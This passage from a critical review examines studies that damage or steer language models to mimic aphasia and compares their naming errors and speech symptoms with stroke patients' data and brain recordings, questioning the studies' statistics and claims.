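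ALLT.AI, the company that markets the method, is less careful. Fridriksson is its chief executive and a part owner, and it holds patents related to the procedure. In its press release, *ALLT.AI Publishes First-Ever Study Using Brain Lesion Data* (2026), the company says that "the AI failed like a human brain" and stresses that nobody trained the model on the brain's two streams. That is true of LLaVA, but the regressions that produced the predicted lesions were trained on patients whose brains have those streams.

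The paper denies that the match implies equivalent mechanisms, or that the model has rediscovered the brain's anatomy. But its introduction says that if damage to a model component and damage to a brain region cause corresponding errors, that is evidence that the two perform related computations. This study can't provide such evidence, because it never pairs a component with a region. Europa Press' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA* reported that the journal *Patterns* had published the research. Fridriksson told the agency that the patterns of failure correspond, not the actual structures, but that the approach replaces correlation with cause and effect. It does so within each system, since the noise caused the model's errors and the strokes caused the patients', but the link between the two systems is still a correlation.

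Fridriksson and colleagues propose a more direct test that reverses the procedure, starting with a patient's errors and looking for the model damage that best reproduces them. If the best match was consistently damage to the middle layers for patients with semantic problems, and damage to different layers for patients with phonological problems, the model's organisation would resemble a division of labour found in the brain.

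### A damaged copy for every patient

Yang and colleagues ran a search of this kind in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, though they were mainly interested in how well the model could fit each patient. They had complete naming tests from 278 patients. They tested the model on the 158 drawings it could name before being damaged, then scaled the counts up to the test's full 175.

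Their grid combined 40 layers, ten proportions of units receiving noise and ten noise levels from 1.1 to 2.0, for a total of 4,000 settings. They ran each setting with 50 random seeds, which produced 200,000 damaged copies to match against each patient. The seed determines which units receive noise and the noise values, so two copies with the same setting can make different errors.

A copy matched a patient on a type of response if their counts differed by no more than two standard deviations of the variation between sessions, which Yang and colleagues estimated from 156 people who had taken the test twice. This rule is reasonable, because a model shouldn't have to resemble a patient more closely than the patient resembles themselves a little later. But it is also generous, with a tolerance of about 16 answers for correct responses and 23 for neologisms. The average patient produced 14 neologisms,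 so a copy could produce anywhere from none to 37 and still match that patient's count.

The search found a copy that matched at least six of the seven types of response for 97.8 percent of patients, and one that matched all seven for 79.5 percent. These figures depend heavily on how many copies the search can try.

| How the damaged copy was chosen | Patients matched on six or more types (percent) |
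|---|---|
| One at random | 13.4 |
| Best of five at random | 34.9 |
| Typical seed at the patient's best setting | 55.8 |
| Best of 4,000 settings, averaged over seeds | 90.9 |
| Best of all 200,000 copies | 97.8 |

If each try had a one in 1,000 chance of matching a patient, 200,000 tries would still produce about 200 matches. The drop from 97.8 to 55.8 percent shows how much the fit depends on the seed. Yang and colleagues interpret this as extra sensitivity from the choice of particular units within a layer. That may explain part of the drop, but picking the best of 50 noisy results also improves the fit even when the noise is meaningless. To separate the two effects, one could choose the seed using half of the drawings and test the match on the other half.

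They did run one comparison with equal numbers of tries. They drew five of LLaVA's real error profiles at random and checked whether any matched a given patient, then did the same with five artificial profiles generated from the statistics of LLaVA's output. At six or more error types, the real profiles matched 34.9 percent of patients and the artificial ones 25.8 percent. At five or more, the real profiles had no advantage, matching 62.7 percent of patients compared with 63.4 percent for the artificial ones.

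Because 97.8 percent is far above these baselines, Yang and colleagues conclude that the matches reflect how the error types vary together. But this comparison sets the best of 200,000 copies against the best of five. The fair comparison is 34.9 percent with 25.8 percent, a real but much smaller difference. A search through 200,000 artificial profiles might also have matched nearly everyone.

The smaller difference is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes the artificial profiles in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, the researchers drew each type of response independently, which destroys any correlation between types. Every patient's seven counts add up to 175, but counts drawn this way usually wouldn't unless they were rescaled afterwards. The artificial profiles might therefore have matched the patients less well simply because their totals were wrong. According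 to the supplement, the artificial profiles preserve the correlations, so the advantage of the real ones must come from something subtler. Under either description, both sets of profiles derive from LLaVA, so the comparison can't show how often a damaged system of another kind would match the same patients.

How the model was damaged also affected the fit. In early trials with 81 patients, noise matched 80.7 percent of patients on six or more types, while two procedures that set weights to zero did so for 56.2 and 54.2 percent. Yang and colleagues chose noise partly because it matched the patients best, which is the kind of flexibility that Roberts and Pashler warned about. They also consider noise more biologically plausible because it leaves damaged connections partly working. That may be true of the tissue around a stroke, but dead tissue contributes nothing, so zeroed weights are a closer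 analogy for it.

### Which units, and which layer

A stroke that damages the language network usually causes aphasia, while damage of the same size elsewhere may leave language intact. Yang and colleagues tested whether the effect of noise in LLaVA similarly depended on which units received it. They identified the units that responded most selectively while the intact model named the test drawings, and added noise only to those.

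Targeting the selected units made almost no difference. Over 20 seeds, damage to those units matched 58.3 percent of patients on six or more types, compared with 59.4 percent for units chosen from the whole layer. The best setting was the same for 264 of the 278 patients. LLaVA may still have specialised units for naming, because the selection method may have missed them, and Yang and colleagues point out that similar overall rates could hide differences between individual copies. But the quality of the match clearly doesn't depend on damaging the units that seem most involved in the task, although we would expect it to if shared naming machinery explained the match.

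The search results also complicate the reverse test, because a patient's error profile doesn't identify a single place in the model. For six example patients, Yang and colleagues compared the setting that contained the single best copy with the setting that did best on a typical seed. One patient's best copy had noise in 30 percent of the units in layer 34, while the setting that did best on a typical seed had weaker noise in 10 percent of the units in layer 10. Both could reproduce the patient's profile on at least six types. For the other five patients, the two layers were closer together, between one and eight layers apart, so the fit depends somewhat on location. A researcher running the reverse test would have to consider every layer that fits a patient, and then check whether patients with similar deficits still cluster.

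### Errors of sound

The clearest mismatch is in formal errors, where a similar-sounding word replaces the correct one, such as "buttercup" for a butterfly. Formal errors reached about 8 percent of LLaVA's responses when half the units in its most susceptible layer were damaged. Among patients for whom formal errors were the dominant error type, they averaged 38 percent, or 67 of 175 answers.

Yang and colleagues note that formal errors were the dominant type in four of the six patients they couldn't match on six types. But formal errors were dominant in 68 of the 278 patients, about a quarter, so the search counted some 64 of these patients as high-quality matches. A high-quality match needs to agree on only six of the seven types, so it can miss the patient's most common error.

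The shortage of formal errors makes sense because a formal error is a real word that sounds like the right one, and LLaVA doesn't organise its vocabulary by sound. When Yang and colleagues rescored about 37 million of its responses by stricter rules, formal errors made up 1.3 percent. Nonwords that shared some sound with the target were more common, but only about a third of the clear cases kept at least half of the target's sounds. The model's mixed errors were even less convincing. In 99.6 percent of those that met the standard criterion, the only resemblance in sound was a single shared first or last sound. By that criterion, "cow" for "cat" is a mixed error, although a system with no information about sound could easily produce it.

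LLaVA lacks the second stage in Dell's account of naming, which assembles a word's sounds. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang and colleagues therefore predicted that the model and the patients would make selection errors on the same drawings, but not sound errors. Their data came from 88 patients, most of whom had taken the test many times, and they counted abstruse neologisms separately from other nonwords. For each drawing, they compared how often patients and damaged copies of the model gave each type of response. The table gives the rank correlations across the 175 drawings, where 1 means that both ranked the drawings in the same order and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated.

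| Response | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Aligned | 0.50 |
| Unrelated error | Aligned | 0.44 |
| Mixed error | Aligned | 0.41 |
| Semantic error | Aligned | 0.32 |
| No response | Open | 0.42 |
| Nonword resembling the target | Open | 0.35 |
| Formal error | Not aligned | 0.11 |
| Abstruse neologism | Not aligned | 0.08 |

The last two correlations were too small to distinguish from zero. This is a better test than the search for matching profiles, because the researchers first named a mechanism and then derived from it which comparisons should show no correlation. The prediction wasn't completely blind, since they already knew that the model made few formal errors. But it could still have been wrong, because the number of errors doesn't determine which drawings they occur on.

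The evidence best supports a difference between the two systems. People have a stage of naming that LLaVA lacks, and their errors differ accordingly. The evidence for a shared process of selecting words is weaker, because some drawings are harder to name for almost any person or model. "Stethoscope" is a rarer word than "ball", and it was hard for both the patients and the model. Four smaller models also tended to do worse on the same drawings as the patients, with correlations for correct answers between 0.21 and 0.27.

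The nonword result shows how a match could arise without a shared mechanism. LLaVA has no stage that assembles sounds, yet it produced nonwords for some of the same drawings as the patients did. Word length alone might explain this, because a longer word has more sounds for a patient to get wrong and often more fragments for the model to join wrongly. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that some nonwords may arise during word selection. Comparing only words matched for number of sounds and number of fragments would help decide between the two explanations.

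The model and the patients also failed in different ways on the drawings they both found hard. Leaving aside silences, the patients' most common type of error matched the model's on none of the 175 drawings. The overall profiles for each drawing still looked very similar by a standard measure, largely because the measure included correct answers and silences.

Yang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.75 between patients' scores on the Western Aphasia Battery and the quality of the match. Higher scores on that test mean milder aphasia, so the milder patients were harder to match, probably because people who name most drawings correctly leave little variation for the model to match. Yang and colleagues seem to reverse this result when they present it as further evidence of the missing stage. They say that severely affected patients were harder to match because those patients make more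 errors of sound.

### Two papers, one model, opposite layers

According to Fridriksson and colleagues, LLaVA's first five layers are relatively robust to damage. They suggest such layers might be redundant, and that developers could perhaps remove them to make models smaller. Yang and colleagues found the reverse. Averaged over all their settings, the model's accuracy at naming the drawings was 20.2 percent after damage to the first layer and 71.9 percent after damage to the last. Damage to the first ten layers mostly left the model unable to answer.

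Both groups used LLaVA 1.6 with the same noise formula, and they share many members. The obvious difference between the studies is the noise level, which ranged from σ = 0 to 1.9 in the first and from 1.1 to 2.0 in the second. Weaker noise would make every layer look more robust, but it would reverse the order of the layers only if the early ones did much better than the late ones at low noise and much worse at high noise.

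By a rough calculation, including the lower noise levels would not reverse the order of the layers. Suppose that the model named everything correctly at the 11 noise levels from 0 to 1.0, whichever layer was damaged, and that Yang and colleagues' averages held for the nine levels from 1.1 to 1.9. Accuracy over all 20 levels would then be about 64 percent for damage to the first layer and 87 percent for damage to the last. The gap would narrow from 52 percentage points to 23, but the first layer would still be more fragile. The order could change if accuracy at low noise were much lower than assumed for the late layers, but Fridriksson and colleagues report near-perfect performance under mild damage.

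The discarded profiles are a better candidate. Fridriksson and colleagues removed settings in which the model gave no response more than 95 percent of the time, and according to Yang and colleagues, heavy damage to the early layers typically has this effect. If the comparison of layers used only the remaining settings, it would miss the early layers' worst failures and make those layers look robust. Fridriksson and colleagues describe the filter as part of the later mapping to brain lesions, so it may not have applied to the comparison of layers.

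The two groups may also have damaged different weights. Yang and colleagues added noise to every set of weights connected to a chosen unit, including those in the feed-forward block. The supplement to the earlier paper describes the noise in one place as going into the attention weights, and in another as possibly going into any weights in the layer. If it went only into the attention weights, the early layers might really have been more robust to that kind of damage. The scoring also differed. Yang and colleagues found that two rule-based scoring programs recognised no instances of no response and labelled most of them as unrelated errors. Fridriksson and colleagues also used a rule-based program, although they report over 97 percent agreement with human scorers. Mislabelling of that kind could distort the mix of errors at each layer, but it wouldn't turn failures into correct answers.

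The studies also disagree beyond the early layers. Semantic errors peaked after damage to layers 8 to 20 in the first study, but appeared mainly after damage to layers 17 to 29 in the second. The reverse test depends on knowing which layers produce semantic errors, so researchers need to explain these differences before they pair layers with parts of the brain. A simple way to look for an explanation would be to run both procedures at the noise levels they share, using the same weights, drawings and scoring program, and keeping every profile.

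## Broca-like and Wernicke-like output and the comparison of whole symptom profiles

The types of aphasia differ more in connected speech than in naming. Several groups have therefore damaged language models, asked them to describe a picture or tell a story, and checked whether the output resembles Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. If damage in one place made a model's text halting and ungrammatical, and damage in another made it fluent but nearly meaningless, the model's functions would be divided roughly as the classical account says the brain's are.

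### Labelling output by its nearest match

In *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, Wang and Li (2025) damaged a Chinese model that accepts pictures. They compared its descriptions of "Cookie Theft", a drawing from a standard aphasia examination, with those of 51 Mandarin-speaking patients, 16 with Broca's aphasia, 11 with Wernicke's and 24 with global aphasia.

To choose which weights to damage, Wang and Li trained the model further on healthy speakers' descriptions and recorded which weights had the largest gradients, the ones where small changes would most affect the model's fit. They disabled the top 1 percent in each of the model's 224 weight matrices. They then compared the damaged model's descriptions with each group's, using word overlap and an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

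Damage to 16 of the matrices led to output like Broca's aphasia, damage to 5 to output like Wernicke's, and damage to 3 to output like global aphasia. Wang and Li conclude that Broca's aphasia is the hardest type to reproduce, because it requires damage to more of the model. That follows only if all 16 matrices must be damaged at once. If damage to any one of them is enough, Broca's aphasia is the easiest type to reproduce.

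The match with global aphasia is the least convincing. The output consisted of random symbols such as "t-000}", apparently because the lesion had destroyed the model's ability to write Chinese characters. People with global aphasia say very little, but they don't produce random symbols. The similarity measures compare the output only with groups of people, so they can't detect a failure that no person has.

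### Severity without a type

A second group, led by a different Wang, used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers of 64 experts. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) overwrote one expert at a time with random weights, then tested the model on preferring the grammatical sentence in a pair and on judging how similar two sentences were in meaning. They aimed to imitate Broca's aphasia by damaging the experts that mattered for grammar, and Wernicke's by damaging those that mattered for meaning.

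The two sets of experts were hard to separate. Of the 1,024 experts, 1,020 lowered the grammar score when damaged and 551 lowered the meaning score, so at least 547 lowered both. Most of the effects were tiny. The researchers ranked the experts by effect size and left undamaged four that were near the top of both lists. Damaging the top 10 percent for grammar reduced grammar accuracy from 75 to 57 percent (chance is 50 percent). Damaging the top 10 percent for meaning reduced the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.57 to 0.11.

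These drops show that the experts matter for the tests used to choose them. To show two separate deficits, the study would need a double dissociation and evidence that random damage of the same size does less harm, but it reports no random lesions.

The paper's evidence that the model resembles patients is a set of sample answers to the question of how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A patient with Broca's aphasia said "The the bread. Jams. Peanut butter." The model with damage to its grammar experts wrote about a "classic classic classic classic classic peanut butter and jelly sandwich". Both answers contain repetition, but the patient names the ingredients and leaves out most of the grammar, while the model repeats one adjective.

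A simulated therapy froze the damaged experts and trained the rest. Training on everyday dialogue raised the grammar score from 57 to 65 percent. Training on examples from the grammar test itself raised it to 99 percent on the remaining examples. The intact model scored only 75 percent, so this training probably taught the damaged model how to do the test rather than restoring the ability it had lost.

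The group's next study did include random lesions. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained OLMoE further on the speech of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and ranked the experts by how much they contributed to learning it. They measured each weight's contribution by summing |gradient × weight| over all training steps. They did the same with groups of feed-forward units in OLMo, a related model without experts. They damaged between 0.5 and 2 percent of the experts or units, taking either the top-ranked ones or the same number at random. For OLMoE, 2 percent is about 20 experts.

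Damaging the top-ranked parts lowered the models' scores more than random damage did. These parts therefore matter more than average, but perhaps for language in general rather than for anything specific to a type of aphasia. A better control would rank the parts by training on healthy speech, as Wang and Li did, and damage the same number of top-ranked parts.

The score was the Aphasia Quotient, the overall result of the Western Aphasia Battery, calculated from a subset of items that a text-only model can attempt. In the standard weighting, spontaneous speech counts for up to 40 points, and comprehension, repetition and naming for up to 20 each. A patient who gets 20 points for speech, 20 for comprehension and 10 each for repetition and naming scores 60. So does a patient who gets 30 for speech, 10 for comprehension and 10 each for the other two. The first patient looks more like someone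 with Broca's aphasia and the second more like someone with Wernicke's. The total measures severity, so it can't show which type a patient or a model has.

In the model without experts, the scores after Broca-targeted and Wernicke-targeted damage converged as the damage grew. In OLMoE, Wernicke-targeted damage lowered the score faster. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a separation between the two types, but it could mean that one set of experts is more important. Separate results for the four subtests would have been more informative. The clinical cutoff isn't much help either, because the intact models scored between 94.0 and 94.8 and any score below 93.8 counts as aphasia.

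The researchers did have a classifier that distinguishes the speech of people with Broca's aphasia from that of people with Wernicke's. It gave the intended label to between 80 and 95 percent of the texts they tested. But those texts came from the models trained on patient speech, not from the damaged ones, and a model trained to imitate patients can sound like them without being damaged.

### A search guided by a classifier

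*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) deals with both gaps. It describes a classifier that gives damaged models' answers one of five labels, which are healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, conduction or anomic aphasia, and failures that people don't have. The researchers trained it on 2,584 transcripts from AphasiaBank, a database of speech from people with aphasia and healthy speakers. In the transcripts, people tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers added 259 "model scrambles", mostly outputs of damaged models with faults such as stray brackets and endless repetition.

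The classifier then guided a search for attention heads to remove:

1. Remove each head on its own, and rank the heads by how probable the target label is for the resulting answer.
2. Remove heads together in that order until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Restore as many heads as possible while keeping the probability above 0.5.

The researchers compared this search with others, including Wang and Li's gradient method, described in the preprint *Emergent modularity in large language models* (2025). The comparisons covered up to 42 combinations of seven models, the two tasks and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, or any aphasia).

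| What the search damaged | What guided it | Settings that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Classifier | 38 of 42 |
| Weights with large gradients | Classifier | 25 of 42 |
| Attention heads | Similarity to patients' transcripts | 2 of 42 |
| Weights with large gradients | Similarity to patients' transcripts | 2 of 36 |

What guided the search made more difference than the kind of damage. This is to be expected, because two of the searches optimised the same classifier score that the researchers used to judge success. The gradient method did better by its own measure, which assigned the intended type in 15 of 48 attempts. Of the 47 answers long enough to score, the classifier labelled 35 as scrambles.

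Success therefore means that the search found a set of heads whose removal pushes one answer to one prompt over the classifier's threshold. Even the smallest of these models has 128 heads, which allows more than 10³⁸ sets. Some of the answers do sound impaired. After losing 101 heads, Llama-2-13B-chat began and ended its Cinderella story with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." But "You have to ask for it!", which is a well-formed sentence, also counted as Broca's aphasia. A different search repeatedly produced "I don't know, but it's a good one!"

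Human experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90 percent of the damaged models' answers, so the search didn't merely exploit quirks of the classifier. However, among test transcripts with no duplicate in the training data, the classifier recognised only 30 of the 79 from people with Wernicke's aphasia.

The results on other prompts are stronger evidence against the claim of a subtype. A person with Broca's aphasia has it whatever they are talking about, but when the researchers gave the damaged models new prompts, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. The models were still impaired, and in the tests beyond the original story or recipe they typically got 4 of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 when intact. The lesions evidently damaged language in general, and the search had selected the ones that happened to look right on a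 single prompt.

The effect was also fragile. For a median of 83 percent of the heads in a lesion, restoring that head alone was enough to lose the target label. Only 13 percent of the resulting answers looked like healthy speech, while 80 percent were scrambles. One would expect a slightly smaller stroke to cause a slightly milder form of the same aphasia.

When Broca and Wernicke lesions were made in the same model for the same task, a median of 54 percent of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one. Across 13 such pairs, the lesions shared 517 heads, three times as many as expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the model's language functions are densely entangled. A head whose removal made an answer more Broca-like also usually made it more Wernicke-like, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

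Some of this overlap has less interesting explanations. In several models, most heads change nothing when removed individually, so they tie in the ranking, and the search adds them in the same order for either target, starting from the first layer. The classifier's five probabilities also have to add up to one. It usually assigns nearly all of the probability to healthy speech when the model is intact, so removing any important head can raise the probability of both types. If general damage accounts for the overlap, we can't use the overlap to infer how the model organises grammar and meaning.

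### Steering an intact model towards aphasic speech

The same researchers also tried steering. They had each model read the transcripts as though they were its own answers, and averaged its internal activity separately for patients with one type of aphasia and for healthy speakers. The difference between the two averages was the steering direction for that type. They tried eight layers and eight strengths to find a setting that worked, then added the direction to the running state at one layer while the intact model answered.

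Steering carried over to new prompts much better than the lesions. Two experts labelled the answers, and an answer counts towards a type in the table if either expert chose that type.

| Answers to new prompts | Labelled Broca's | Labelled Wernicke's |
|---|---|---|
| Steered towards Broca's | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Steered towards Wernicke's | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

So the models contain information about how the two groups speak, in a form that can change what they write. But this is weak evidence about how language breaks down, because the researchers built the directions from patients' speech and every part of a steered model still works. An actor can also learn to speak like someone with Broca's aphasia, and we wouldn't conclude anything about the actor's brain from a convincing performance.

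The directions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia were also mostly the same. Their median cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.79 and 0.90, depending on the model and task.

If steering and lesions acted on the same mechanism, removing the aphasic direction from a damaged model might restore normal speech. Removing it stopped 53 of the 54 successful lesions from producing their target, but 52 of the resulting answers were scrambles. Removing a random direction did the same for 50 or 51 of the lesions, so the effect was not specific to the aphasic direction.

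### The Text Aphasia Battery

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged models systematically and recorded all the symptoms that appeared, rather than searching for damage that would produce a particular type of aphasia. They used the Text Aphasia Battery, which adapts a short clinical test to systems that only read and write. Its tasks cover producing connected text, understanding words and sentences, and repeating words or sentences. A scorer marks whether each of 21 symptoms is present in each answer.

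The study covered five models of about 1 billion weights from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each of the 2,528 lesions set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. The damaged models produced 112,426 scored outputs. For comparison, Roll and colleagues used 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, with 1,000 from healthy speakers and 1,000 from speakers with each of five types of aphasia. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both sets.

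| Symptom | Human texts (percent) | Damaged models' outputs (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2 | 14.4 |
| Off topic | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Word-finding failure | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Empty speech | 14.1 | 0.2 |
| Repetition loop | 10.9 | 43.4 |

These failures look very different, but part of the difference comes from the medium. A person who can't find a word pauses, says "uh" or calls it "the thing", and the transcript records this. A language model produces a next token however uncertain its prediction is, and nothing requires it to write out a hesitation.

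The repetition loops come mostly from how the models generated text, not from the damage. Roll and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, which tends to make small models repeat themselves even when they are intact. On prompts that asked for connected text, the group of symptoms that includes loops had an average rate of 33.4 percent in damaged models and 32.3 percent in intact ones. The rate for semantic symptoms was 4.3 percent with damage and 4.4 percent without.

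The average lesion therefore changed very little, partly because many lesions were mild and partly because damage in the last 30 percent of a model's layers had almost no effect. So the table compares texts mostly from people with aphasia to outputs from models that were mostly hardly more impaired than undamaged ones. A fairer comparison would select the lesions that did serious harm and match them to patients of similar severity. The rates also depend on the choice of models. Models trained to follow instructions had 81 percent fewer symptoms than their base versions, and damaging a single layer of a model with 7 billion weights produced no detectable symptoms.

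A second comparison used 561 texts that speech-language pathologists had annotated when the battery was validated. Under a rule based on the classical syndromes, 50 of the 306 human texts fitted a syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. The syndromes are idealisations, and most of the human texts didn't fit one either. But at the human rate, about 42 of the model texts should have fitted, so chance can't explain why none did.

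In the pathologists' annotations, Roll and colleagues also found 33 pairs of symptoms with at least a modest positive correlation in the human texts and 3 in the model texts. This difference is harder to interpret because rare symptoms have little chance of appearing in the same text. If word-finding failure is as rare in these model texts as in the main sample, we would expect it in about one of the 255.

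### What the models and patients have in common

Roll and colleagues did find some resemblance. Across the larger samples, pairs of symptoms that often occurred together in people also tended to do so in models, with a correlation of 0.37. Leaving out texts with repetition loops raised it to 0.66. But the model texts in this comparison included some from intact models, so the damage may not explain the correlation. The correlation fell to 0.04 when the models chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, with a penalty on repetition. If the resemblance depends that much on how tokens are chosen from a model's output probabilities, it is weak evidence about the model's internal steps.

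Another limit is that the symptom scores depend on which model assigns them. When a second model, Gemma 4, rescored 300 outputs for ten of the symptoms, it agreed with Gemini on 93.6 percent of the judgements. Scorers often agree by chance when most symptoms are absent, and after correcting for this, agreement was a moderate 0.46, where 1 is perfect. With a scorer from the Qwen family, the corrected figure was 0.03, which is almost no agreement beyond chance. Roll and colleagues therefore treat the individual symptom results as descriptions under one fixed scorer and put more weight on the overall profiles.

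Their clearest results come from comparing different parts of the models with each other. Damage to feed-forward blocks led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text than damage to attention. The difference was small but remained after several changes of scorer and decoding method. Grammatical symptoms peaked after damage to the earliest layers, several semantic symptoms after damage in the first half of the layers, and symptoms of sound and fluency after damage about 60 percent of the way through. Yang and colleagues found a similar order in LLaVA, where damage to middle layers led to semantic errors and damage to late layers led to invented words. However, symptoms of sound were rare in the smaller models, with an average rate of 0.2 percent.

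Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasic symptoms reflect how the human brain is organised, and are not an inevitable result of disrupting language. Their data are evidence against the view that every competent language system must break down the way the human one does. They are weaker evidence against a shared algorithm, because two systems that run the same program can still fail differently, especially when they are damaged in different ways, and zeroing part of one matrix isn't much like a stroke.

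### How a coarse label creates agreement

The earlier studies and Roll et al. can both be right about their data, because a label shows which type is nearest but not how close the match is. The following figures are invented.

| Percentage of texts with | Very short sentences | Unclear meaning | Repetition loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 10 | 60 | 10 |
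| Damaged model | 10 | 5 | 80 |

If we treat each row as a point in space, the model is 87 units from Broca's aphasia and 89 from Wernicke's, so a program limited to those two labels will classify it as Broca-like. But the two types are only 64 units apart, so the model is further from either of them than they are from each other. The model's main symptom, the repetition loop, does not affect the label because it is equally common in both types.

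Roll and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each human group's symptom profile and the profile for damage to each kind of weight matrix. Cosine similarity compares the shapes of two profiles and ignores their overall size. The weight matrices include the key matrix in the attention heads and the up and gate matrices in the feed-forward block.

| Human group | Key | Up | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
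| Anomic aphasia | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Broca's aphasia | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Healthy speakers | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Damage to the gate matrix best matches Broca's aphasia, and damage to the up matrix best matches Wernicke's. These matches don't show that damage to different parts produces different types of aphasia, because damage to any of the seven kinds of matrix, including the up matrix, resembles Broca's slightly more than Wernicke's. The only match that survived correction for the number of comparisons was between anomic aphasia and damage to the key matrix, which is also the best match for healthy speakers.

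Roll and colleagues also tried a test that needs no labels. They measured the probability a Gemma model assigned to the words of 50 patients and 50 healthy speakers. If damage made the model more like a patient, the patients' words should have become more probable relative to the healthy speakers'. The gap between the two groups hardly changed. It was 0.56 standard deviations in the intact model, 0.52 after damage to a key matrix and 0.54 after damage to a gate matrix. They tested only one model and two lesions, and pooled patients with different types of aphasia.

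Making patients' words more probable may not be enough. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* trained partial lesions for this purpose. In 90 of 126 experiments, the words of held-out patients with the target type became more probable and those of the other groups less so, but the model's own answer reached the target in only 25.

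## Giving the same altered sentences to models and brains

Researchers can give a brain and a language model the same garbled sentence, even though they can't make the same lesion in both. Using garbled sentences means they don't have to decide which noise in the model's weights corresponds to which dead brain tissue.

The drawback is that the experimenter changes only the input, and changing the inputs never distinguished the two addition programs. If a person and a model respond differently to an altered sentence, that counts against a shared algorithm, because they don't compute the same function. If they respond alike, we still don't know how either produced its response. Recordings from inside the brain and the model help somewhat, because they show how processing varies from sentence to sentence, and Pylyshyn counted that kind of pattern as evidence about the procedure. But they mostly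 show what information is present, not which step produced it.

The same altered sentence also takes different forms in models and people early in processing. Most people can easily read "lagnuage" as a familiar word with two letters swapped, whereas a language model probably receives several unfamiliar fragments. Models cope with such words too, but *Word Form Matters* (2025) argues that they do it differently. The models relied mainly on the word's form, with a fairly fixed pattern of attention. According to earlier research on reading, people rely more on context when a word's form stops helping. If that is right, people and models tolerate the same perturbation for different reasons.

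### Sentences chosen to raise or lower brain activity

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used a language model to pick sentences that would change brain activity in new people. They first scanned five people reading 1,000 varied six-word sentences, and averaged the activity of the left-hemisphere language network across readers to get one number per sentence. They then fitted an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's internal activity, using GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. For sentences left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.38, and noise in the scans limited any model to about 0.56.

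Next they ran about 1.8 million sentences through the encoding model and kept the 250 with the highest predicted response ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). Three new people read these, mixed in with the original 1,000. Their response was 85.7 percent higher for drive sentences than for the original sentences, and 97.5 percent lower for suppress sentences. When four more people read sentences of each kind in blocks, the differences shrank to 12.9 percent higher and 56.6 percent lower. The percentages look lopsided partly because they depend on the size of the ordinary response. On a standardised scale, the shifts in the first design were about equal, at 0.27 and 0.29.

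This is a much better test than finding a damaged model that fits a patient, because the researchers fixed their predictions before scanning the new participants, so the predictions could fail. Some did fail in a variant where Tuckute and colleagues altered existing sentences, instead of searching for them, to push the predicted response up or down. In two people, the altered sentences raised activity by 57 percent but didn't lower it, probably because many of them read like lists of words, which the encoding model had never been fitted to. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) reports a similar limit. Researchers using its method have a language model write text that fits an explanation of what an encoding model responds to, then check whether reading the text changes brain activity as predicted. The method works only if the new text is similar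 to the text used to fit the encoding model.

It is less clear what successful control shows about how the brain or GPT-2 XL processes a sentence. One drive sentence was "Turin loves me not, nor will," and one suppress sentence was "We were sitting on the couch." A reader can see that these differ without looking inside a neural network. Tuckute and colleagues measured surprisal, which is how unexpected the words are, and had people rate the sentences on ten other properties. Among the original 1,000 sentences, more surprising ones produced stronger responses, with a correlation of 0.30. Sentences that people rated as more common produced weaker responses, and this correlation was stronger, at −0.41. Sentences that were easy to picture also produced weaker responses.

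The network responded most strongly to sentences that were moderately grammatical and plausible, and less to both ordinary sentences and near-gibberish. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that a string of words must resemble language enough to engage the network at all, and that beyond that point harder sentences produce more activity.

So any system that can detect odd but still recognisably English sentences should be able to find ones that raise activity in the language network. GPT-2 XL's internal activity does contain information beyond surprisal, since encoding models based on surprisal alone predicted the responses substantially less well. A stricter control would combine all eleven properties into a formula, use it to choose drive and suppress sentences, and test whether they work as well. An encoding model based on BERT, which uses the words on both sides of each word at once, also predicted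 the responses well. People can't use words they haven't reached yet, so good predictions evidently don't require processing a sentence in the order people do.

Tuckute and colleagues claim only that the model and the brain have similar representations, and they say the similarity need not extend to the implementation. Even for this claim, their evidence is only one number per sentence. It is possible to control a response without knowing the mechanism that produces it. For example, someone who knows which films people find frightening can raise or lower an audience's heart rate by choosing films, without knowing how the heart works.

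### Shuffled and missing words

In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of a sentence an encoding model needs. They used existing scans of 10 people who had read short passages, 627 sentences in all. They fitted the encoding model using GPT-2 XL's activity on the intact sentences. Then they gave GPT-2 XL altered versions of sentences left out of the fitting and measured how well the encoding model still predicted people's responses to the originals, an accuracy called a brain score.

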